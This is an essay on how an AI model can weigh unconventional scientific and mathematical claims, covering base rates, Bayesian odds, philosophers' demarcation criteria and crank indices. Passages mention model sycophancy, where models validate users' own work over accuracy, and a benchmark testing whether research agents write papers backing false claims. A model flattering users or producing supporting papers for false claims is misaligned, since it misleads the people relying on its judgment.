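# How an AI should judge unconventional technical claims

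## The question and the two ways to get it wrong

An unconventional technical claim is one in science, mathematics or engineering that contradicts accepted results or goes well beyond them, such as a proof of a famous conjecture or a new theory of gravity. People used to send such claims to professors, but many now take them to an AI model first. What criteria should the model use to avoid both believing nonsense and dismissing a real discovery?

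Suppose an AI research assistant gets three requests. One user attaches a forty-page proof that P differs from NP and asks whether it is correct. Another wants a paper, with experiments and figures, on a generator that puts out more energy than it takes in. The third user is a biologist who added synthetic viral RNA to cells and measured the activity of CXCL10, an immune gene, six hours later. The activity fell, though according to textbooks it should have risen, and the biologist asks how to interpret the result.

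P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and specialists disagree about how near a proof is. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advises readers not to expect AI to settle the matter soon. A week earlier, another theorist, Scott Aaronson (2026), had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof now felt close. So the user's theorem is probably true, but it is doubtful that these forty pages prove it.

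The generator contradicts the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested principles in physics. Similar requests already appear in tests of research agents, AI systems that plan, run and write up research with little human direction. *PseudoBench* (2026) gives an agent a claim with supposed evidence and requires a finished paper supporting the claim. Its sample task is about a perpetual motion machine. The agent isn't asked whether the claim is true, so it would have to offer that judgment unprompted.

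The CXCL10 measurement is adapted from a laboratory report that Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) devised for an experiment on language models in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*. They point out that two findings can disagree without contradicting each other, because both could be true for different doses, tissues or time points. In their scenario, the disagreement could also come from a copying error that flipped the signs in a laboratory's records, so that rises appear as falls.

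### Kinds of claim

Claims that look equally odd at first can be true, false, or too vague to be either. The claim about the generator is false. *PseudoBench* illustrates the difference with three claims about light: a speed of about 299,792 kilometres per second is true, 299,792 metres per second is wrong, and "Light is God's ruse" is not even wrong, because no measurement could support or contradict it. Many amateur theories seem to be too vague in this way. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) addresses people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, and finds that their ideas are often a set of fuzzy descriptions that lead to no concrete prediction.

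The CXCL10 result is unproven but testable. Someone can repeat the experiment with fresh cells and check the labels.

Other claims are surprising but true, such as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, needs a running time of at least 2 to the power *cn*, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. OpenAI published a faster algorithm with a proof in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Anthropic released its own refutation, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that two researchers soon posted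 simpler versions. A month earlier, an email announcing the same result would have looked like it came from a crank.

"False" and "true" describe how the world is, "unproven" describes what anyone knows so far, and "vague" describes the wording, so these kinds do not lie on one scale. *PseudoBench* blurs them a little because its working definition of "not even wrong" includes both claims that violate well-established principles and claims that nobody could falsify. The claim that a perpetual motion machine works violates such principles, but someone could falsify it by building the machine and measuring its energy output.

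Only some unsound technical claims are pseudoscience, although the word is the usual candidate for a label covering all of them. Pseudoscience is doctrine presented as science that lacks the reliability or the conduct of science. Philosophers have long argued over how to draw its boundary, but they agree more about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) describes three biochemists. The first runs a single experiment whose result her colleagues attribute to experimental error. The second runs one sloppy experiment after another and always reads them as proof that a favourite protein has a role in muscle contraction which other scientists do not accept. The third is sloppy in several areas but promotes no theory. In common usage, only the second is doing pseudoscience, because she persistently promotes a deviant doctrine; the other two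 are doing bad science. Such doctrines tend to come with defences against counterevidence. The entry observes that a palaeontologist who has misidentified a thigh bone will probably give way to good arguments, whereas a typical creationist will evade them.

By that standard, the P versus NP manuscript, with its gap on page 31, is a failed proof, not pseudoscience. The CXCL10 reading may be an artefact or a discovery. The generator comes closest to pseudoscience, but calling it that adds little to saying it will not work. The label is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on how someone responds to objections over years, and a model reading one document can't see that.

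### Credulity and reflexive orthodoxy

A judge of such claims can make two errors: credulity, which is accepting or promoting a false claim, and reflexive orthodoxy, which is rejecting a claim because it is unconventional, without weighing its evidence. Aaronson repeats a friend's remark that illustrates both errors. Cranks spent years claiming to have solved the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, and now that real solutions have begun to arrive, cranks claim to have refuted them.

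Avoiding one of these errors is easy. In a hypothetical set of a thousand unconventional claims, of which ten are true, a judge who rejects every claim never accepts a false one but also rejects all ten true ones.

| | The claim is true (10) | The claim is false (990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 0, correct | 0, credulity |
| **Judge rejects** | 10, reflexive orthodoxy | 990, correct |

If ten of 1,000 claims are true, a judge who rejects them all accepts no false claims and is right 99 per cent of the time, but misses every discovery. A judge who reads the claims and accepts eight of the true ones, along with twenty false ones, is right only 97.8 per cent of the time. Yet only the second judge's verdicts help distinguish true claims from false ones. When true claims are rare, high accuracy can be a sign that a judge is rejecting claims without examining them.

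Credulity is defined by its outcome, accepting a false claim, while reflexive orthodoxy is defined by how the judge reached the verdict. A referee who weighs the CXCL10 data carefully, doubts them, and turns out to be wrong was unlucky, not reflexively orthodox. A referee who rejects the generator paper unread is reflexively orthodox even though the verdict is right, because the same method would also have rejected the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

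### Priors, evidence and odds

The arithmetic of evidence needs a few terms. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. The "given kind" is the reference class, the group of similar claims from which the judge takes the base rate. A prior is the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence at hand, and a base rate is often the best place to start one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and is simplest in odds:

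posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A smoke alarm goes off while someone is cooking. Real fires break out in this kitchen on one evening in a thousand, so the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 999. The alarm sounds on 90 per cent of evenings with a fire and 3 per cent of evenings without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. The posterior odds are therefore 30 to 999, or about 1 to 33. That is a probability of about 3 per cent, which is already reason enough to go and look. Then the cook sees thick smoke coming under the kitchen door. Suppose this is a hundred times more probable with a fire than without one, even given that the alarm is already sounding. The odds become 100 to 33, and the probability rises to about 75 per cent. The ratio for the smoke has to take the alarm into account because burnt toast can cause both, and treating them as independent evidence would exaggerate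 the danger. A claim with a low prior can still become believable, but it needs more evidence.

Experts do reason this way, at least when asked for a number. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a probability that P differs from NP: 97 per cent at first, 95 after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and 96 after AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November. The odds are roughly 32 to 1, then 19 to 1, then 24 to 1. Aaronson therefore treated the refutation as about 1.7 times more probable if P = NP than if P ≠ NP, and the later proof as about 1.3 times more probable if P ≠ NP. The refutation was one of the biggest shocks in the history of the field, but it moved Aaronson's estimate by only two percentage points, because a startling result can be almost as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

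Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Gerhard Woeginger collected papers that try to settle P versus NP on *The P-versus-NP page*. None has succeeded, since the question is still open, and a manuscript from a stranger seems to belong in that class. But Aaronson assumes that proofs directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which now come with Lean certificates, are correct unless something suggests otherwise. The prior probability that the forty-page manuscript is correct can range from close to zero to close to one, depending on which class it falls into.

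Priors can also have weaker support than their holders' confidence suggests. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why theorists believed certain conjectures. One conjecture was that no algorithm could find three numbers in a list that add up to zero much faster than the known one. Theorists based this belief on personal opinion and on the fact that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. Gasarch conceded that those failures are not mathematical evidence.

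A model can get the CXCL10 question wrong because it starts out too sure of the textbook, or because it misjudges how strong the readout is as evidence. These errors have different remedies, so it helps to separate a model's prior from its updates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) does this by taking the log odds before and after a model reads each experimental result. The difference is the weight the model gave to that result, whatever its prior was.

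### How a model's position differs from a referee's

Human experts mostly don't read unconventional claims. Gasarch explained why on the blog Computational Complexity (2009), saying that time is short, that debunking proofs is not worth it for most people in the field, and that anyone who has debunked a few and then argued with the authors will agree. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but the excuse is weaker for a model, which can read forty pages in moments and answers nearly everyone who writes to it.

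Answering everyone also causes problems. A model repeats the same error whenever the same issue comes up, whereas two referees at least have different blind spots. The generator's inventor can also start new chats and ask again until an answer is favourable. Eggsyntax warns that people also take criticism from a fresh model back to the model that praised their idea, which then explains the criticism away.

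A model also learns from text that stops at a cutoff date. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner guest asking whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. News of one came the next morning. Aaronson could update immediately, but a model that cannot search the web and whose training text ended that summer has only sources in which the Riemann hypothesis is open and the exponential time hypothesis has not been refuted. It will mistake a user who correctly reports the new results for a crank.

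Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. *PseudoBench* connects this training to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A journal referee, by contrast, is often anonymous and has little to gain from pleasing an author. Models often respond to a user's own work with validation instead of criticism, so the review prompt that eggsyntax recommends never mentions that the work is the user's own.

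Finally, a model often has only what the user chooses to show it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, asks the authors when stuck, and for some very hard results simply trusts them and the colleagues who have presumably read the paper. A model can be just as suspicious, but it cannot call the biologist's laboratory to ask who labelled the tubes, and if the user leaves out the two repeat experiments in which CXCL10 rose, it cannot learn about them from the conversation.

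### Five positions

There are five main positions on how a model should judge unconventional technical claims. The oldest is to apply a demarcation criterion, a rule for telling science from pseudoscience or other non-science, and set aside whatever fails it. A quicker method is to judge by the author and the presentation, on the assumption that cranks have more in common than their theories do. A third position is deference to expert consensus, where the model reports what specialists in the field believe because they are more likely than the model to be right. On the evidential view, the model starts from a prior and revises it by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, without sorting claims first. The last position is that a model can postpone its verdict and engage in pursuit, which means working on a claim to find out whether it is true, without accepting it.

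## Criteria that separate science from pseudoscience

A demarcation criterion gives a judge a way to set a claim aside before finding out whether it is true. If a doctrine fails the criterion, nobody has to examine its supposed evidence, because that evidence could not have supported it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have mostly looked for criteria that people can apply without specialised knowledge. With such a criterion, a school board, a court or a language model could apply the same rule to a theory of gravity and a cancer cure, whether the claim came from a professor or a stranger.

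### Popper's falsifiability

The best-known criterion comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who traced it in *Science* (1962) to Vienna in 1919. He and his fellow students were discussing Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which explains much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmations everywhere. Popper, who did social work with Adler, once described to him a child's case that didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to the count.

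Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases were no sounder than this one. Adler had interpreted each of them through the theory and then counted it in the theory's favour. To show how little this proves, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and the second achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory fits either act equally well, the act that happens is no evidence for it.

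Einstein's theory, by contrast, could have been refuted by observation. It implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun's edge appear slightly shifted away from it. The predicted shift was 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what Newton's theory gives if light consists of particles. Astronomers can measure it by photographing the stars during a total eclipse and again at night, then comparing the distances between the stars in the two photographs. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and reported the shift that Einstein had predicted. Popper called such a prediction risky, because anyone who did not know the theory would have expected a result that contradicted it.

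Karl Popper proposed that a system of statements is scientific only if it can conflict with some conceivable observation. The more a theory rules out, the better it is, and a confirmation counts only if the theory might have failed the test. People can always save a refuted theory by adding an assumption just to protect it, but each time they do, the theory becomes less scientific. By this standard, psychoanalysis was never testable, and astrologers escaped refutation by making vague predictions. Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

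Few of Popper's friends believed in 1919 that Einstein was right, so the contrast they noticed wasn't between a true theory and false ones. Popper wrote that science often errs and that pseudoscience may stumble on the truth. He pointed out that Newton's explanation of the tides by the moon's pull descended from astrological lore about heavenly influences. Galileo, one of the founders of physics, had reflexively rejected the lunar theory of the tides, probably because of those origins.

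The most direct way to apply Popper's idea is to ask whoever makes a claim which result, named in advance, would make them give it up. Judging whether a whole theory is falsifiable is harder than it looks, and even Popper had trouble with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he once classed Darwinism as an untestable metaphysical programme, because he thought natural selection amounted to little more than the statement that survivors survive. He retracted this view in 1977.

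### Why a failed prediction may refute nothing

Scientists never test a theory entirely on its own. To get a prediction *O* from a hypothesis *H*, they also need auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ about the instruments, the samples and the conditions:

if *H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ, then *O*

If *O* does not occur, it follows only that at least one item on the left is false. In the CXCL10 experiment, *H* is the textbook account, on which viral RNA raises the gene's activity. The auxiliary assumptions include that the cells were alive, that the RNA got into them, that six hours was the right time to measure, and that nobody swapped the labels. The measured fall in activity refutes the conjunction of *H* and the auxiliary assumptions, but it refutes *H* itself only if all those assumptions are true.

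Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, though the two made different claims. Massimo Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, explains that Duhem meant adjustments within the domain of the theory under test, whereas Quine thought people could adjust anything in the web of knowledge, even the laws of logic. Only Duhem's version matters much to working scientists, but it is enough to challenge Popper's criterion. The historian Michael Gordin (2021), in *On the Fringe*, observes that if every disconfirming result refuted a theory, schoolchildren who botch standard experiments would have refuted all of modern science by now. Even the eclipse results were less clear than Eddington made them seem, and it took several more years to get results that were beyond dispute.

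Scientists are often right to blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. The search led to Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong in that case, and Einstein's accounted for the discrepancy. The two proposals had the same logical form, so astronomers at the time could not have used it to tell which was right.

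### Lakatos's research programmes

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) concluded that Popper had been wrong to judge single theories instead of whole research programmes. Scientists, he said, do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core that they refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt included assumptions about how the atmosphere refracts light and how many planets there are.

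Lakatos held that every research programme faces anomalies all the time, so anomalies alone don't discredit one. He judged a programme by what its supporters' changes to the theory lead to. A programme is progressive if it predicts novel facts, meaning facts that nobody had expected or that rival programmes had ruled out, and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only ever change the theory to accommodate facts they already know.

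His example of progress was Halley's comet. When Newton published his theory in 1687, many people took comets for signs of divine anger, and Kepler had thought that they travelled in straight lines. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that the comet of 1682 moved in a long ellipse and would return around 1758. It did, when both men were dead. (Lakatos told the story as a prediction accurate to the minute, which is too good. Halley gave roughly a year.)

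Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. He said it had predicted that the working class would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist states would have no conflicts of interest with one another. After each prediction failed, Marxists found an explanation, such as a theory of imperialism to account for rising wages. They had made bold predictions of the kind Popper admired, but their later explanations predicted nothing new that came true.

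Lakatos's test separates the prediction of Neptune from an empty excuse, because astronomers could check the supposed planet's position. But the test takes time to apply. Lakatos said that new programmes deserve lenient treatment because they may need decades before they predict anything, and that it isn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it around. A judge who follows him can describe how a programme has done so far, but can seldom say that its supporters should abandon it.

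### Criteria about communities

Some philosophers looked at how a theory's supporters respond when it runs into trouble. Paul Thagard proposed a criterion of this kind in 1978, with astrology as the test case. He considered a theory pseudoscientific if it met two conditions. First, it has progressed less than its alternatives over a long period and faces many unsolved problems. Second, its community of practitioners makes little attempt to solve those problems, shows no concern for comparing the theory with its rivals, and considers confirmations and disconfirmations selectively.

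An experiment described by McGill University shows the behaviour Thagard meant. Six astrologers tried to match 23 birth charts to 23 people, using photographs and long questionnaires that an astrologers' federation had written. Each got between zero and three right, with an average of one. Handing out the charts at random would also get one right on average, because each chart has a 1 in 23 chance of going to its owner. The federation concluded that astrology may not always give quantifiable results but works nonetheless. Popper had called astrology irrefutable, but these astrologers took a fair test and failed it. Astrology looked unscientific here because the failure did not change the federation's view.

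Thagard's criterion has the odd but sensible consequence that a doctrine can be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another, because its rivals improve and its community stops trying to develop it. An individual also can't meet the criterion alone, because someone with a theory and no followers has no community whose conduct a judge could examine.

Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pseudoscience, defines a claim as pseudoscientific if it is unscientific and belongs to a doctrine whose leading proponents try to create the impression that it represents the most reliable knowledge of its subject. A creationist textbook meets both conditions when it denies that humans and other primates share ancestors. If the same book describes the structure of DNA correctly, that passage isn't pseudoscience, because it is right. An error about the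 structure in a good chemistry textbook is just a mistake, because it isn't part of such a doctrine.

Hansson suggests that a claim is unscientific when it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available. This definition works across fields with very different methods, and it allows for change. Maintaining that Newton's theory of gravity is exactly right would be pseudoscience today, though it was excellent science in the nineteenth century. But the definition leaves the judgment to specialists in the subject, since they know what the most reliable knowledge is. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, accepts this and argues that Popper's metaphor of demarcation hides it. The metaphor suggests that anyone can identify pseudoscience, just as anyone can see which side of a marked border a house stands on, but judging a claim about muscle proteins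 requires some knowledge of biochemistry. If Hansson is right, there is no criterion that works in every field without specialised knowledge.

### Lists, weights and family resemblance

Since doctrines can go wrong in many ways, many authors have replaced the single criterion with a list. One of Hansson's has seven items: belief in the special authority of some person, experiments that others cannot repeat, handpicked examples, unwillingness to test, disregard of refuting information, tests that can only confirm, and giving up good explanations without replacing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one researcher combined 21 such lists into 70 criteria. Lists of crank signs are cruder and concern the author and the style more than the doctrine.

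A list of criteria needs a rule that turns its items into a verdict. The simplest is to give each item a weight, add up the weights of those that apply, and call the doctrine pseudoscience if the sum reaches some threshold. Suppose a doctrine relies on handpicked examples and its supporters avoid testing it, but nothing else on Hansson's list applies. If every item has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 3, the doctrine scores 2 and is not classified as pseudoscience. Raising the weight of unwillingness to test to 2 brings the score to 3, which reverses the verdict. The verdict therefore depends on the weights, and nobody has a principled way to choose them.

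Family resemblance is a looser criterion, under which a field counts as science if it has enough of the typical features, even if it lacks some that physics has. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that no single feature is common to all games. Many have a winner, but solitaire arguably doesn't, and people learn the word "game" from examples without needing a definition. Pigliucci, who edited the 2013 volume *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* with Maarten Boudry, applies the idea to science, following a suggestion by John Dupré.

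Pigliucci places fields on a chart with two scales, one for empirical support and one for the coherence and depth of the theory, instead of simply labeling them science or pseudoscience. Particle physics and evolutionary biology are high on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but so far no new evidence, and much of social science has plenty of data but incomplete theory. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is near the middle on theory and low on evidence. Astrology is near the bottom on both scales because its claims have failed every properly controlled test and its principles contradict most of physics and astronomy. Pigliucci suggests that fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, could make the positions precise, though he admits that people would argue about how to measure them.

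Boudry (2019), in *Diagnosing pseudoscience in real life (a tribute to Sven Ove Hansson)*, defends identifying pseudoscience by its symptoms, much as a doctor diagnoses a disease. He argues that a theory can lack support in countless ways, but there are fewer ways to create a false impression of support, and these are similar from field to field. This gives the items on a list of symptoms a common rationale, which most lists lack. However, such a list can miss honest mistakes, which may show no symptoms of pretence.

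### Laudan's case against any criterion

Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from pseudoscience. He held that such a criterion would have to meet three requirements. It must classify the clear cases correctly, counting physics as science and excluding doctrines that are plainly not science. It must also identify a difference in how well founded the beliefs are. A difference in salaries, for example, would be of no philosophical interest. Finally, it must be precise enough for people to tell whether a given activity meets it.

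Laudan next asked what logical form the criterion should take. A necessary condition is one that every science meets. If astrology fails it, astrology is not a science, but a field that passes might still not be one. A sufficient condition is one that only sciences meet, though some sciences might fail it. To say that evolutionary theory is science and creationism isn't, a judge needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Laudan added that the arguments for any criterion should be especially compelling, because people will use it to justify actions with moral, social and economic consequences. He also observed that philosophers had often designed their criteria to discredit particular opponents. Aristotle wanted to embarrass the Hippocratic doctors, and Popper was targeting Marx and Freud.

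Older criteria had already failed. Aristotle held that science is certain and explains things by their first causes. Medieval scholars therefore denied that mathematical astronomy was a science, since astronomers predicted where the planets would be without knowing why. Galileo and Newton stopped requiring first causes but still required certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory may turn out to be wrong, so certainty could no longer be a criterion. Their successors appealed to the scientific method but could not agree on what it was.

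More recent candidates, in Laudan's view, go wrong by excluding parts of science, by admitting things that are not science, or both.

| Proposed mark of science | What it wrongly excludes or leaves unclear | What it wrongly admits |
|---|---|---|
| Observation can verify it | Universal laws, which nobody can check in every instance | The claim that the Earth is flat |
| Observation can falsify it | Claims that something exists, such as atoms | Perpetual-motion builders and circle squarers who name a result that would change their minds |
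| It is well tested | New conjectures | The carpenter's knowledge that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint |
| It makes progress | Acoustics between 1750 and 1780 | Military strategy |

Laudan had two objections to the defense of Popper that testability comes in degrees and physics has more of it than astrology. First, Popper's own measure can compare two theories only when one implies the other, and no respectable theory implies astrology. Second, even if relativity were more testable, it would not follow that anyone should believe it more, because a claim's testability depends on its meaning rather than on the test results that determine whether it deserves belief.

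Laudan inferred from these failures that the sciences share no feature that separates them from other fields. Some scientific theories are well tested and some are speculative, and the same is true of theories outside science. He concluded that philosophers had confused what makes a belief scientific with what makes it well founded. He thought the first question was uninteresting and probably unanswerable. In his view, people need only judge the evidence and reasoning behind each claim to avoid wishful thinking, and calling a claim "unscientific" after that adds only scorn.

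Laudan's argument against any single mark of science is strong, but his alternative, asking whether a claim is well tested, is harder to apply than it sounds. He conceded that philosophers were still a long way from saying when a claim counts as well tested. A judge who takes his advice therefore still faces a hard problem, though it at least concerns the question the judge wanted to settle.

### Replies to Laudan

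Pigliucci's main reply is that Laudan asked for too much, because hardly any useful concept has strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Biologists use the concept of a species every day, though they still disagree about how to define it. Pigliucci also rejects Laudan's view of the history as one failure after another. He thinks philosophers proposed the obvious answers first, found out what was wrong with them, and moved on to better ones, much as physicists did after Newton.

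Boudry's *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* takes its title from a Norse tale. Loki bets his head and loses, then tells the winners that they may have the head but no part of the neck. Since nobody can say exactly where the neck begins, he keeps both. Loki is wrong to treat a vague boundary as if it meant there were no head to take, and Boudry thinks Laudan made a similar mistake. Boudry also separates two tasks. The territorial task is to mark off science from other respectable ways of knowing, such as history or carpentry, and little depends on where that line runs. The genuine task is to tell science from its counterfeits, such as creationism and astrology. Laudan's example of the mitre joint is a problem only for the territorial task.

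Hansson defends the concept of pseudoscience because a mistaken palaeontologist and an evasive creationist should be handled differently. He also thinks a strict definition is possible, provided each discipline supplies its own criteria for applying it.

Pigliucci's discussion of young-earth creationism shows what calling a claim pseudoscience can add to calling it false. The claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old is testable and false. When shown the evidence, a creationist may answer that the dating methods are flawed for some unexplained reason, that the laws of physics have changed, or that God made the world look old to test people's faith. These defences turn the false claim into a doctrine that no evidence can refute, which is useful to know before arguing with its supporters.

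Philosophers disagree about the criteria, but nearly all of them count astrology, homeopathy, dowsing and creationism as pseudoscience. That agreement would be unlikely if the word meant nothing, so the replies to Laudan succeed in defending the concept. They do less to show that it helps in judging new claims. The agreed cases are all old doctrines with long records of failed tests and evasive supporters, but the claims a model is asked to judge usually have no such record. One of Pigliucci's two scales is empirical support, so placing a new claim on his chart first requires answering Laudan's question of how well the evidence supports it.

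### The label as a weapon

Gordin points out that "pseudoscience", like "heresy", is a name people give to others' views, never their own. People have fought over such labels for as long as anyone has claimed authority about nature. A Hippocratic text on epilepsy from the fifth century BC attacks faith healers and charlatans while proposing its own theory of the disease. Creationists and UFO enthusiasts now quote Popper to argue that they, not their opponents, are the scientists.

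In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from non-science. He studied how scientists describe science in public when they want authority, money or independence, and found that the description depends on whom they are competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and empirical when he was competing with the clergy, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers.

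States and churches have used the label "pseudoscience" to suppress theories. Lakatos recalls that the Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory in 1616 and lifted the ban only in 1820, and that the Soviet Communist Party condemned Mendelian genetics as pseudoscience. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in a Soviet prison.

The label "pseudoscience" can still be deserved. Astrologers would be wrong about the planets even if astronomers had selfish reasons for saying so. But the label can be hard to remove because, as Gordin notes, a doctrine that is given it loses legitimacy and funding, and its supporters then struggle to pay for the experiments that might have cleared it. A language model learns from text in which people have already applied the label. If many writers call something pseudoscience, the model can infer which side won the dispute, but it still has to check whether that side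 won with evidence.

### The criteria applied to three requests

The user's forty-page proof that P differs from NP makes no empirical prediction. Popper deliberately placed mathematics and logic outside the empirical sciences, so his criterion cannot determine whether the proof is sound. Stretching the criterion to call a proof falsifiable if a reader could find a wrong step in it would not help, because every clearly written proof would then pass, whether valid or not. It would pass clearly written proofs by Laudan's circle squarers, who attempt the impossible task of constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass.

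Lakatos's test does no better, because a valid proof can settle one question without leading to further results. The items about experiments on Hansson's list don't apply to a proof, and a polite, carefully argued manuscript may well show none of the other signs of pseudoscience and so pass despite the gap on page 31.

The claim about the generator is falsifiable, since anyone can measure the machine's output, and it is false. It is also bold in Popper's sense, since hardly any prediction conflicts more sharply with what physicists expect. This doesn't count against Popper, who offered falsifiability as a test of whether a claim is scientific, not whether it is true. But a model that uses falsifiability as a filter will not reject the claim.

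The answer under Lakatos's test depends on what counts as the programme. Perpetual motion in general has failed for centuries, but the inventor can say that this mechanism is new and ask for the leniency due to a budding programme. Pigliucci's chart correctly places the claim near the bottom of both scales, but only because the judge already knows the evidence for conservation of energy. A list of symptoms is easier to get around. The user wants a finished paper with experiments and figures, and a capable research agent could remove the symptoms without correcting the error by writing one that reports repeated trials, discusses objections and appeals to no authority.

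The biologist's CXCL10 reading dates from yesterday, so it has no track record and is neither progressive nor degenerating. Thagard's criterion requires a community and a long period, and the claim has neither yet. The claim is falsifiable, but it would be falsifiable whether the fall in activity was real or came from a copying error.

This is also the case in which a multi-criterion account could do the most harm. The reading conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available, which meets half of Hansson's definition of pseudoscience. A hasty judge could add that nobody else has repeated the experiment, and confuse that with the criterion about experiments that others cannot repeat. The biologist does not meet the other half of the definition, having promoted no doctrine and only asked what the result means. The definition does not settle whether the gene's activity really fell, so someone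 has to check the labels and run the experiment again.

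## Judging a claim by its author and presentation

Repeating an experiment takes days, and checking a long proof can take longer. Most people judge whether a claim deserves that effort by what they notice first, such as who wrote it and how it looks. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (January 2008), Aaronson asked how a reader could tell "in ten minutes or less" whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading.

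A preprint had just announced a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Aaronson had not read it, because reading every such paper would have left him no time for anything else. Three people told him it looked good. László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, dropped everything else to study it, and the proof turned out to have an error. Aaronson worried both about missing a genius and about spending his life checking the work of cranks.

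A quick sign is useful if it is much more common in false claims than in true ones. Aaronson estimated from experience, without publishing a count, that at least 60 per cent of wrong claims of a mathematical breakthrough came from authors who didn't use TeX, the standard program for typesetting formulas. Suppose that only 3 per cent of correct claims came from such authors. The likelihood ratio for a manuscript without TeX is then 3/60, or 1/20. If the prior odds that the manuscript is correct were 1 to 50, they fall to 1 to 1,000 before anyone reads the argument.

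A model that only has to read a manuscript has less need than a busy professor to use the author and presentation as shortcuts for judging it. These shortcuts matter more to a research agent deciding whether to spend days of computing time on an idea.

### Baez's index and Aaronson's ten signs

The best-known list of warning signs is *The Crackpot Index* (1998) by the mathematical physicist John Baez. He had spent a long time moderating an online physics forum, according to the reprint *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. The index starts each text at −5 points and adds points for its faults, so a high score is bad. A statement that is widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, a vacuous one 2 and a logically inconsistent one 3. Faults of manner add more, with 5 points for each word in capitals and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The largest penalty,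 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable prediction.

Suppose the generator's inventor sends a letter that makes three statements physicists agree are false and puts two words in capitals. It opens by mentioning twenty years of work (10 points), stresses that the inventor worked alone (10 more), and brings up Galileo. The score is

−5 + 3 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 68

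Only 3 of those points concern physics. The 50-point penalty doesn't apply to the letter, because its claim is testable. The starting credit leaves some room for dissent, since a sober paper with a single statement that most physicists reject would score −4.

In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell adapted the list for a mailing list on prime numbers and added a rule that subtracts 5 points from an author's score for each refereed publication in a closely related area.

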